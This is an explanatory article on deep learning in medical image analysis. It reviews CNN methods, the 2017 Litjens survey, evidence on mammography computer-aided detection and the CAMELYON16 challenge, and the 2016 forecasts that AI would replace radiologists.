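# Deep learning in medical imaging: the 2017 survey by Litjens and colleagues and the forecast that AI would replace radiologists

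## Medical image analysis before deep learning, and how a convolutional network works

Medical image analysis is the use of software to extract information from X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, retinal photographs and microscope slides. Researchers have worked on it since the 1970s. Within a few years in the mid-2010s, their main method became deep learning, which trains a model of many layers directly on labelled images. Litjens, Kooi and colleagues (2017) recorded the change in *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of more than 300 papers. In 2016, while the change was under way, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images.

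Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time on direct image interpretation. They spent the rest overseeing examinations, discussing results with the treating doctors and sometimes with patients, teaching, and checking which scan a patient should have. A radiologist who reads scans remotely all day presumably spends a much higher share of the time on interpretation.

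Developers design medical image analysis software for narrow tasks. Classification assigns a label to an image, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Detection locates something in the image, such as a lung nodule. Segmentation marks which pixels of an image, or voxels of a 3D scan, belong to an organ or lesion, so that a doctor can measure a tumour's volume. Registration aligns two images, such as this year's brain scan and last year's, so that the same anatomy has the same coordinates in both.

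### Scoring a test

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a test flags, so a test with 80% sensitivity finds 48 cancers and misses 12. Specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears, so at 95% specificity it clears 9,443 of the 9,940 healthy women and raises 497 false alarms. Only about one in eleven of the 545 women with a positive result has cancer. Overall accuracy would be a useless measure here because a program that called every woman healthy would be right 99.4% of the time.

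The example is invented but realistic. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, gives sensitivities from 55% to 91% and specificities from 84% to 97%, depending on the type of mammography.

Most programs output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The screening example contains 60 × 9,940 = 596,400 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and an AUC of 0.9 means the woman with cancer has the higher score in 90% of them. A hospital cannot work out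 from the AUC how many women it will call back, because that depends on the threshold.

### From written rules to handcrafted features

According to Litjens and colleagues, researchers from the 1970s to the 1990s built image analysis programs by hand from simple operations. One step picked out edges and lines, another grew a region outward from a starting pixel by adding similar neighbours, and a third fitted circles or ellipses to the result. Litjens and colleagues compare these chains of rules to the expert systems of the same period, which used many if-then-else statements, and call both brittle.

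By the end of the 1990s, researchers were increasingly using example data to set part of the program. They usually still chose the features by hand. These handcrafted features were image measurements, such as edge strength or texture, which a program passed to a statistical classifier. Each image became a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier learned from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between diseased and healthy points.

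That decision could be very hard to get right. *Differentiation Between Nodules and End-On Vessels Using A Convolution Neural Network Architecture* (Lin, Hasegawa and colleagues, 1995) describes a typical case. A blood vessel that runs parallel to the X-ray beam casts a small round shadow on a chest film, much like a lung nodule. Radiologists tell the two apart partly by contrast, because a vessel tends to stand out more sharply than a nodule of the same size. A programmer might therefore measure radius and contrast. An earlier program that took this approach reached an AUC of 0.94, but it had many parameters to adjust by hand, and a spot crossed by a rib has no clear size or contrast.

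### How a convolutional network works

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a layered model that slides small filters across an image and combines their responses into a prediction. The model learns these filters during training, so researchers don't have to specify features to measure, such as radius or contrast.

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. In one 3×3 filter, for example, every row is −1, 0, 1. To apply it to a 3×3 patch of the image, a program multiplies each pixel by the weight in the same position and adds up the nine products. A patch of even brightness gives 0. A patch whose left column has brightness 10 and whose right column has brightness 50 gives 3 × (50 − 10) = 120, so this filter responds to vertical edges. Programmers in the 1970s wrote such filters themselves, whereas a CNN starts with random weights and training adjusts them.

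The network slides the filter across the image one pixel at a time and records the response at each position in a new grid, called a feature map. A 256×256 image yields a 254×254 map. A layer usually has many filters, and each produces its own map.

Next the network adds a constant, the bias, to every value in the map and applies a non-linear function. A common choice replaces negative values with zero. With a bias of −20, the edge above has a value of 100, which this function leaves unchanged, and the even patch has a value of −20, which becomes 0. In symbols, the new map is σ(W ∗ X + b), where X is the input, W the filter, ∗ the sliding operation, b the bias and σ the non-linear function. Stacking layers would be pointless without σ, because a chain of linear operations is equivalent to a single one.

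Pooling then shrinks the map, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which turns 254×254 values into 127×127. This reduces computation, and a lesion one pixel further to the left produces nearly the same output.

The next layer applies its own filters to these smaller maps, and so on. Each unit in a later layer draws on a larger area of the original image, so later filters can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and whole shapes. The last layers connect each unit to every value in the previous layer instead of using sliding filters. They output one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "disease" scores 2 and "healthy" scores 0, the probability of disease is e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88.

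Training needs images with known answers. For each image, the network computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.13 if the patient above had the disease and 2.13 if the patient was healthy. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The cycle repeats over many small batches of images. Fitting all the layers together this way, from raw image to final answer, is called end-to-end training. One drawback, Litjens and colleagues point out, is that the loss is usually not the quantity doctors care about, such as the AUC.

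The sliding filter also needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer. A 3×3 filter has nine weights and a bias, whatever the size of the image. A single unit connected to every pixel of a 256×256 image needs 65,536 weights, and it would have to learn separately what a nodule looks like in each position. The 1995 network of Lin and colleagues took 32×32-pixel patches as input and had ten 5×5 filters and 7,840 hidden units. The filters had 250 weights in total. If each hidden unit had its own connection to every pixel, the same layer would have needed about eight million.

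### Why the method waited until 2012

Researchers were already applying CNNs to X-rays in 1995. Lin and colleagues trained one on 93 patches, 40 of nodules and 53 of vessels, which they rotated and mirrored to produce eight times as many. Training took about three hours on a workstation. On 112 new patches the network reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for an expert radiologist. But the task was very small, and the comparison involved only one radiologist. The researchers had also cut out the patches by hand, avoiding the centre of the lung, where vessels crowd together and even radiologists struggle. They checked the network against the test patches throughout training, which may have slightly inflated the result.

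Lo, Lou and colleagues (1995) came closer to a usable system in *Artificial convolution neural network techniques and applications for lung nodule detection*. A conventional program searched the whole chest film for round objects, and a CNN finally decided whether each one was a nodule. The process took about 15 seconds per film.

The idea then went mostly unused in medicine for well over a decade. Litjens and colleagues say this was because researchers lacked efficient ways to train networks with many layers and computers were too slow. In 2006, several groups partly solved the first problem by training deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data and then fine-tuning the whole network, but this took a lot of engineering. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. A CNN called AlexNet won by a large margin.

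*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters, trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. On the 2010 version of the ImageNet test, the correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 18.9% of images, a considerably lower error rate than any earlier method had achieved. Very little of the design was new. Litjens and colleagues call it "in essence" very similar to LeNet, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits. AlexNet used a non-linear function that made training faster, but the more obvious difference is scale. The contrast between 1.3 million photographs and 93 patches of chest film suggests that a shortage of labelled images had held medicine back as much as slow computers had.

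Even then, medical researchers took time to switch to CNNs. Many were trying other ways to learn features from data, such as clustering similar image patches, and CNN papers became common only in 2015 and 2016.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

By then, handcrafted features had reached millions of patients through computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots for a human reader. In June 1998 the FDA (1998), the US regulator of medical devices, announced that it had approved the ImageChecker, which scanned mammography films with a laser. The radiologist first read the films as usual, then switched on the markers and looked again at the marked areas. In the manufacturer's studies, radiologists found almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the device, up from about 80 without it.

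Medicare, the US insurance programme for older Americans, then began paying up to $15 extra for each screening mammogram on film that a computer digitised and analysed. The payment started on 1 April 2001 and was set out in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memorandum from HCFA, the agency that ran Medicare at the time. Computer-aided detection was used on under 5% of US screening mammograms that year. By 2008 the figure was 74% among Medicare patients, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). Mousa gives the same percentage for all US mammograms by 2010, but the underlying data cover only Medicare and stop in 2008.

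Results in everyday practice were much less encouraging than those in the manufacturer's studies. The first large analysis covered about 430,000 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to distinguish such a gain from chance.

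*Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, a larger study published in 2011, used more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities, 25 of which used CAD. Specificity fell less than in the earlier study. According to NEJM's summary, it went from 91.9% to 91.4% with CAD, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. CAD did not raise the detection rate, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found with it were no smaller and no earlier in stage.

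Both studies could be criticized for using film and for including many radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was practically the same. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. CAD did increase detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. They reported that CAD cost over $400 million a year. They did not count biopsies, so the evidence for extra biopsies comes mainly from the study of 43 facilities.

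None of these studies assigned CAD at random, but a randomised trial in England had results more favourable to it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women in England, where two radiologists read each mammogram. Among women whose films went through both procedures, two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198, with recall rates of 3.4% and 3.9%. This is good evidence that CAD could replace a second reader in that setting. The trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it does not show how much the software added. However, Mousa cites a pooled review in which computer aids left detection unchanged and raised recalls by 10%, while a second human reader found more cancers and slightly reduced recalls.

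One problem with CAD was the number of marks it made. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even in the most optimistic case, where CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. In a laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, including 31 from women who later had an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between two screening rounds after a negative screen. With CAD they caught the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings instead of 16.9%.

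CAD also did harm when it failed to mark a cancer. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which breast screening specialists who read films with computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a separate group who read the same films unaided identified 68%. The gap was widest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because readers assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD in 2018.

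## What the 2017 survey found

Litjens and colleagues were nine researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. One of their stated aims was to show that deep learning had spread through all of medical image analysis. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for "convolutional" or "deep learning" and got over 700 hits. They left "neural network" out of that search because it would have returned many papers about the brain. They also searched the preprint server arXiv and the titles of papers from four conference series, checked the references of every paper they selected, and consulted colleagues. They excluded papers without results on medical images and papers that only fed handcrafted features into an ordinary neural network. They made their last additions on 1 February 2017, and the journal *Medical Image Analysis* published the survey online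 that July.

The final list had 308 papers, 242 of them from 2016 or January 2017. Since 2015, 47 papers had dealt with classifying a whole exam, meaning one or more images that lead to a single diagnosis. Of these, 36 used CNNs and the other 11 used autoencoders or restricted Boltzmann machines, which typically learn from unlabelled images before being fine-tuned.

These counts show that papers on deep learning multiplied and that CNNs displaced other deep networks. The counts do not measure what share of medical image analysis used deep learning, because the search would have missed a 2016 paper that relied on handcrafted features alone. Searching for "convolutional" may also have tilted the list slightly towards CNNs. The growth in papers does not establish that deep learning worked better than older methods, because researchers can take up a fashionable method before anyone knows whether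 it does.

### Results from challenges

Public challenges provide better evidence because teams run their methods on the same held-out medical images, which allows old and new methods to be compared directly. In PROMISE12, a challenge to segment the prostate on MRI, an algorithm from the company IMorphics held first place for almost five years. It fitted a flexible template of the prostate's usual shape and brightness to each scan. A 3D CNN overtook it shortly before the survey appeared. In SLIVER07, a ten-year-old liver segmentation challenge, CNNs displaced similar template methods at the top of the ranking in 2016.

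The lung nodule results support the same conclusion, although they come from two challenges that used different scans. Systems in ANODE09 classified candidate nodules using handcrafted features, whereas all the top systems in LUNA16 used CNNs. But the best LUNA16 systems relied on rule-based software to find the candidates, much as Lo and colleagues had done in 1995. In a 2015 contest on the data science platform Kaggle, 192 teams competed for $200,000 by measuring the heart's volume on MRI when it was fully relaxed and fully contracted. All the top teams used deep learning.

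At a 2016 conference, a researcher from a leading maker of mammography CAD described a few weeks of experiments with AlexNet, trained on the company's own images. According to Litjens and colleagues, the network outperformed handcrafted systems that had taken years to engineer. They cite *Detection of soft tissue densities from digital breast tomosynthesis* (Fotin, Yin and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a form of mammography that reconstructs the breast in slices. Other researchers could not repeat the comparison because the company's data were private. But AuntMinnieEurope's *New neural network outperforms CAD for mammography* reported that a separate team had found a similar advantage on 45,000 mammography images, over a system the team had deliberately built from a full set of the usual handcrafted features.

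### Programs and pathologists in CAMELYON16

CAMELYON16 compared programs with each other and with pathologists at finding breast cancer that had spread to the sentinel lymph nodes, which are usually the first nodes a tumour reaches. The organisers supplied 270 scanned slides from two Dutch hospitals for training and kept back 129 for testing, 49 of them with metastases. Teams submitted 32 programs, of which 25 used CNNs, including the top 19. The best program had an AUC of 0.994, compared with an average of 0.810 for 11 pathologists and 0.884 for the best of them.

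The pathologists had a harder job than usual. They were asked to read all 129 slides in about two hours, or less than a minute per slide, although they could run over without penalty. They saw one slide per patient, whereas a hospital examines sections from several depths of each node. They also had no access to the antibody stain that Dutch laboratories must use when an ordinary slide looks clear. The organisers had deliberately included many small metastases, which the pathologists often missed. They caught 92.9% of slides with a metastasis of at least 2 mm but only 38.3% of slides with only smaller ones. The scoring may also have helped the programs, which could give any score from 0 to 1, while the pathologists had only five levels of confidence, and the AUC counts a tie as half a success.

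Another pathologist worked without a time limit, spending about 30 hours on the slides, and reached an AUC of 0.966 but still missed 27.6% of the individual metastases. Litjens and colleagues write that the best program outperformed this score. The program clearly beat the pathologists who had a time limit, but its lead over this one could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals were 0.927 to 0.998 for the pathologist and 0.983 to 0.999 for the program.

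*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) reports a result that is probably more relevant to hospitals. An earlier entry from the team that eventually won had an AUC of 0.925 on its own. Combining its predictions with those of the pathologist who worked without a time limit gave an AUC of 0.995, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

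A later trial at a single hospital, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, tested this kind of help in practice. Pathologists spent 3 minutes 41 seconds on the ordinary slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. Sensitivity was 60% with AI and 55.8% without. The trial was not randomised, and 23 of its 27 time measurements came from one pathologist, so the size of the time saving is quite uncertain.

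### Adapting CNNs to medical images

Few medical researchers had anything like the 1.3 million labelled photographs used to train AlexNet. Many turned to transfer learning, adapting a network already trained on other images, usually everyday photographs, to medical ones. This can work because both kinds of image contain edges and textures. Some researchers kept the network's weights fixed and passed its outputs to a conventional classifier. Others fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on medical images.

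Litjens and colleagues found only two papers that thoroughly compared fine-tuning a pre-trained network with keeping its weights fixed, and the results conflicted. Fine-tuning was more accurate for grading knee osteoarthritis (57.6% against 53.4%) but slightly less accurate for classifying thyroid cells (69.1% against 70.5%). Litjens and colleagues leaned towards fine-tuning, mostly because two prominent studies of eye and skin images had used it. In another paper, fine-tuning beat training from scratch on about 1,000 images of skin lesions, but they considered the experiment too small to support a general rule.

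Unlike a photograph, a CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices. A CNN can process the stack with 3D filters, but these need more weights and much more memory than 2D filters. A cube of tissue 64 voxels wide contains 262,144 values, while three flat 64×64 slices through its centre contain only 12,288. Multi-stream networks therefore process a few slices, each in its own stream, and merge the results in a later layer. One system for lung nodules used up to nine slices, cut at different angles through each suspicious spot.

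Researchers also used several streams to combine different scales. One stream might receive a small patch at full resolution and another a larger area at low resolution, so that the network can use both the texture of a lesion and its location.

Segmentation was the most common subject in the survey, and it needed a bigger change in design. A CNN can segment an image by classifying each pixel from the patch centred on it, but neighbouring patches overlap almost completely, so the computer repeats the same calculations many times. A fully convolutional network avoids this by processing the whole image at once. But each round of pooling shrinks the image, and after four rounds a 256×256 image becomes 16×16, which is too coarse to trace the edge of a tumour.

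U-Net, which dates from 2015, restores the lost resolution. It has three main parts:

- The contracting path is an ordinary series of convolutions and pooling steps, which produces smaller and smaller maps.
- The expanding path enlarges the maps again, using filters that the network learns during training.
- Skip connections copy maps from the contracting path to the layers of the expanding path on the opposite side. The next filters can then combine the coarse information about what is present with the fine detail about where its edges are.

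Earlier networks already used learned upsampling to enlarge their feature maps. U-Net added skip connections, and it produces a complete segmentation in one pass.

Other researchers soon extended the design to 3D. One version learned to segment a whole volume from only a few labelled slices. Another, V-Net, changed the training loss, because a small tumour has little influence on the usual loss when nearly all voxels are healthy. V-Net was trained directly on the Dice coefficient, which does not count healthy voxels that the network correctly leaves out. The coefficient is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the network marks 100 voxels, the tumour occupies 80 and 60 are in both, the Dice coefficient is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80), or about 0.67.

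### Where no method had won

Registration, the alignment of two images, had no standard deep learning method by early 2017. Some researchers trained a network to judge how similar two patches were, then used a conventional program to shift the images until they matched. Others trained a network to predict the required shift directly. One such network aligned brain scans 1,500 times faster than the conventional method in 2D and 66 times faster in 3D, with results that looked similar. Litjens and colleagues still declined to recommend an approach, because there were few papers and their methods differed.

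Deep learning had also achieved little success in image retrieval, where a doctor searches an archive for cases that resemble the current one. All the retrieval systems in the survey used CNNs to describe the images, but one performed worse than existing methods, which its developers blamed on small image patches. Litjens and colleagues guessed from progress in other tasks that success was "only a matter of time".

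### How much the architecture matters

Litjens and colleagues reviewed 308 papers and concluded that a network's exact architecture was "not the most important determinant" of a good result. In a 2015 Kaggle contest on diabetic eye disease, many of the 661 teams used the same architectures but got very different scores. The survey suggests that successful teams often stood out in how they prepared their data and in what they knew about the medical task.

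The survey's main example is CAMELYON16, where the winning team raised its AUC from 0.92 to 0.99 by adding stain normalisation, without changing the CNN. Laboratories dye tissue before they scan it, and the shade varies with the laboratory and the scanner. Stain normalisation adjusts every slide to a common colour standard.

The gain in this example may not come from stain normalisation alone, because the team behind the improved entry also used extensive data augmentation, training the network on altered copies of its images. Babak Ehteshami Bejnordi, one of the survey's nine authors, had led the development of the normalisation method and coordinated the challenge. Normalisation also did not guarantee a high score. Chen, Jing and Jackson (2016) combined a CNN with stain normalisation in *Identifying Metastases in Sentinel Lymph Nodes with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and reported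 an AUC of 0.90.

The full CAMELYON16 results are better evidence for the claim:

| Method | Entries | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (22 layers) | 8 | 0.689 | 0.994 |
| VGG | 5 | 0.762 | 0.940 |
| ResNet | 3 | 0.908 | 0.976 |
| Other CNNs and combinations | 9 | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| No deep learning | 7 | 0.556 | 0.761 |

The best GoogLeNet entry scored 0.305 higher than the worst, while the best entries for GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet were within 0.054 of each other. Choosing a good architecture was clearly not enough to score well, but we can't isolate the cause from the table because the teams differed in skill and effort as well as in data handling.

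The choice of network did help, though. Wang and colleagues tested four networks on small patches of tissue. GoogLeNet classified 98.4% of them correctly and AlexNet 92.1%, so AlexNet made about five times as many errors. The team also did a lot of work outside the network. They retrained their program with more examples of the kind of normal tissue it had mistaken for cancer. This leading deep learning entry also used some handcrafted features to classify whole slides. The team took 28 measurements from the network's map of suspected cancer, such as the length of the largest suspicious region, and passed them to a conventional classifier.

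*A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists three later systems that located individual metastases better than the winner on the same test. Their AUCs for classifying whole slides were lower, ranging from 0.967 to 0.985 compared with the winner's 0.994. The survey's claim about segmentation has held up well. A few years later, German researchers built nnU-Net, which uses a fairly plain U-Net and automatically adjusts data preparation and training settings to each dataset. It outperformed most specialised methods on 23 public datasets.

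### Scarce and disputed labels

According to Litjens and colleagues, researchers lacked labels more than images. Most western hospitals had stored their scans digitally for at least a decade and had millions of them, so they considered the common complaint that medicine had too few images for deep learning only partly correct. A radiologist's report is free text, and turning it into a reliable label is a research problem in itself. Labels for segmentation are even harder to produce, because an expert may have to outline an organ on every slice of a scan.

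Detailed labels are less common than overall labels, as the slides from CAMELYON16 and its successor show. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* describes the combined collection. Every slide has an overall label, but only 209 of the 1,399 have hand-drawn outlines of all their metastases. Many of the others contain no cancer to outline, so the shortage is smaller than it appears.

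Experts also disagree. Four radiologists read each scan in LIDC-IDRI, a widely used collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Armato explains in *The LIDC/IDRI thoracic CT database of lung nodules* that they worked independently at first, then each reviewed their own marks alongside the anonymous marks of the other three. They did not have to reach a consensus, and the project deliberately left "nodule" undefined. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, only 928 were marked that way by all four.

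Litjens and colleagues say that disputed nodules outnumbered unanimous ones by three to one. For nodules of this size the ratio is closer to two to one, with 1,741 disputed and 928 unanimous. This much disagreement is still a serious problem for anyone training or testing a program, because if the correct answer depends on which radiologist supplied it, some of the program's "errors" are reasonable differences of opinion. CAMELYON16 largely avoided this problem because its organisers used the antibody stain to settle difficult slides.

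Rare findings make the shortage of labels worse. Developers often train a program to separate "normal" from "abnormal", but the normal group includes harmless oddities and flaws in the image as well as healthy tissue. According to the survey, the resulting programs are often very good at excluding the common kinds of normal image but "fail miserably on several rare ones". Labelling each kind separately would help, but it takes even more expert time. Developers can also train the network more often on the images it gets wrong, as Wang and colleagues did. This tends to fail when the labels are unreliable, presumably because in many of those images the label is wrong.

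Most programs also lacked information that doctors use routinely, such as a patient's age and medical history. One team added such data to its network, but the results improved less than expected. The survey suggests that a handful of clinical facts can have little effect when combined with thousands of image features. Programs that examined small patches of an image often had no information about where in the body a patch came from.

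Litjens and colleagues also worried that doctors could not see why a network produced a given output, which matters when a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. They described methods that highlight what a network responds to and others that estimate how uncertain its output is. They hoped these tools would make doctors and patients more willing to accept deep learning, but had no evidence yet that they would.

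### The bet on unlabelled images

When labels are scarce but images are plentiful, one solution is to learn from unlabeled images. Litjens and colleagues expected two such methods to have an impact. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short description and learns to rebuild the image from it. A generative adversarial network trains two networks in competition, one producing artificial images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. They had found no peer-reviewed paper that applied either method to medical images, so they based their expectation on results from everyday photographs.

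Training on unlabelled images did well, but mostly through methods other than these two. By the mid-2020s, developers were using it to build large models for microscope slides and retinal photographs. For example, a network may have to fill in hidden parts of an image, or give matching outputs for two altered copies of it. Developers then fine-tune the network on a smaller labelled set. Generative adversarial networks were used more to produce artificial images.

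Litjens and colleagues also expected growth in methods that learn from rougher labels, such as one label for a whole slide instead of an outline of each tumour. *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* is a later example, but it notes that most previous studies of lymph node slides had used full supervision. A later review, *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, still lists labelling work among the obstacles to clinical use, along with results that do not carry over from one hospital to another.

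## The forecasts of replacement and their first five years, 2016 to 2021

Hinton made his remark about radiologists on 27 October 2016, at a Toronto conference on machine learning and business organised by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme. Wachter reports in *Premature Autopsy* that Hinton first compared radiologists to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. Hinton then said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic (2024) also quotes his next remark, that it might take ten years, "but we've got plenty of radiologists already".

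Many later quotations omit Hinton's reason. According to the lightly paraphrased version in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, deep learning would outperform radiologists because it could get a lot more experience. A radiologist can read only a limited number of scans in a career, while a network can train on the archives of many hospitals once someone has labelled the images.

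Accounts of the remark differ slightly. Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?* dates it to 24 November 2016, which may be when the video went online. In 2026 Hinton recalled making it in a lecture at a hospital. He apparently made it both there and at the filmed event, because he told Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, that he had said it at a hospital and that it "did not go down too well". In that interview he also repeated that it might take ten years.

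### Three claims in one remark

Hinton predicted that deep learning would read images better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years, and said that people should stop training radiologists immediately. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, remembers finding the argument compelling. Nobody on stage objected. Looking back, Gans considers the prediction within Hinton's expertise, but thinks the advice about training depended on many things outside it.

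The length of medical training makes the advice easier to understand. In the United States, a new doctor spends a year in general medicine, four years in a radiology residency and usually one or two more in a subspecialty. Someone who finished medical school in 2016 would have started work as a radiologist in about 2022 and expected to practice for decades. Even if deep learning took the full ten years, most of that career would come afterwards.

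But the advice still needs a further premise, that hospitals would not need more radiologists than they already had. Better software doesn't guarantee this. Take the estimate that hospital radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that work, each examination would need 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. Hospitals would then need 36% fewer radiologists if the number of examinations stayed the same, but just as many if it grew by 56%. If software only halved the reading time, growth of 22% would be enough. (This assumes that the rest of the work grows in step with the number of examinations.)

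There was already evidence in 2016 that demand could grow this much. Radiologists became much faster when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which productivity rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also became faster, so digital images can't explain all of that rise, but the rise makes fixed demand for scans a poor assumption, as Hinton later accepted.

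### Other forecasts of the time

In September 2016 the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel also predicted, in the New England Journal of Medicine article *Predicting the Future*, that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of pathologists who examine tissue. Radiologists and pathologists mostly interpret digital images, which a program can take as input directly, and Obermeyer and Emanuel expected machines to become more accurate than people soon. According to *Its Elementary Watson*, a set of slides for a later debate, Emanuel suggested in a 2016 keynote speech to the American College of Radiology that computers might replace radiologists in four or five years.

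Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, told The Economist that a highly trained radiologist might now be in greater danger of being replaced than their executive assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence*.

Others expected the job to change instead. In *Adapting to Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed that radiologists and pathologists become "information specialists". Software would extract information from images, and the specialists would interpret it in light of the patient's condition. Jha and Topol thought radiology and pathology might eventually merge.

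Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar view through economics. They treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and they distinguish prediction from judgment, which is needed when nobody can specify in advance what each outcome is worth. If a scan shows a possible tumour, a program may estimate the chance of cancer, but someone still has to decide whether that chance justifies an invasive examination. Better predictions would lead to fewer such examinations, and judgment would matter most when the program predicts that a patient is probably healthy but there is still reason to check. They were unsure whether a radiologist would be the right person to make that decision. They concluded that one radiologist might do the work of many, but they could not confidently call training programmes obsolete.

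Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave the profession's favourite reply to the forecasts: "radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't". Even if he is right, the profession would still shrink if radiologists with AI each read twice as many scans and the total number of scans stayed the same.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a debate on the question at its 2016 meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *How will AI affect radiology over the next 20 years?*, Bradley Erickson expected programs to write structured reports and learn from radiologists' corrections. His opponent, Eliot Siegel, agreed that computers would write good preliminary reports and reliably recognise normal screening exams. But he predicted more radiologists in 20 years, according to RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016). He also worried that the hype would hurt recruitment and said two trainees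 had recently emailed him to ask whether they should quit.

### The studies behind the confidence

The best-known early study came from Google a month after Hinton's remark. Hinton worked there part-time, so he may well have known the results. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a CNN to recognise retinal damage caused by diabetes. They used 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by eye doctors from a group of 54.

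They tested the network on 9,963 photographs from American screening programmes and 1,748 from French hospitals. Its AUC was 0.991 on the American set and 0.990 on the French set. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, its sensitivity on the American set was 97.5% and its specificity 93.4%. In 1,000 such photographs, about 78 show disease that needs a referral, so the network would catch 76 of them and raise 61 false alarms.

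The network did about as well as the individual ophthalmologists in the comparison, and the French result is evidence that it also worked on patients from elsewhere. But the study took the majority opinion of a panel of seven or eight ophthalmologists as the correct answer. The main results also left out the roughly 12% of American photographs that were not fully gradable, and clinics can't leave out those patients.

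Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) had a better standard of truth in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. They fine-tuned a network on 129,450 images of skin disease and compared it with dermatologists on lesions that a biopsy had settled. The number of dermatologists varied between the three tests, which is why accounts of the study disagree about it:

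| Test | Images | Dermatologists | AUC of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common skin cancers or harmless growths | 135 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Melanomas or moles, ordinary photographs | 130 | 22 | 0.94 |
| Melanomas or moles, magnified images | 111 | 21 | 0.91 |

The network did better than the average dermatologist in each test. But the dermatologists had to decide from one image whether to treat or biopsy a lesion, without touching it or asking the patient how long it had been there. Members of the team later found that the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, which dermatologists tend to use to measure lesions that worry them.

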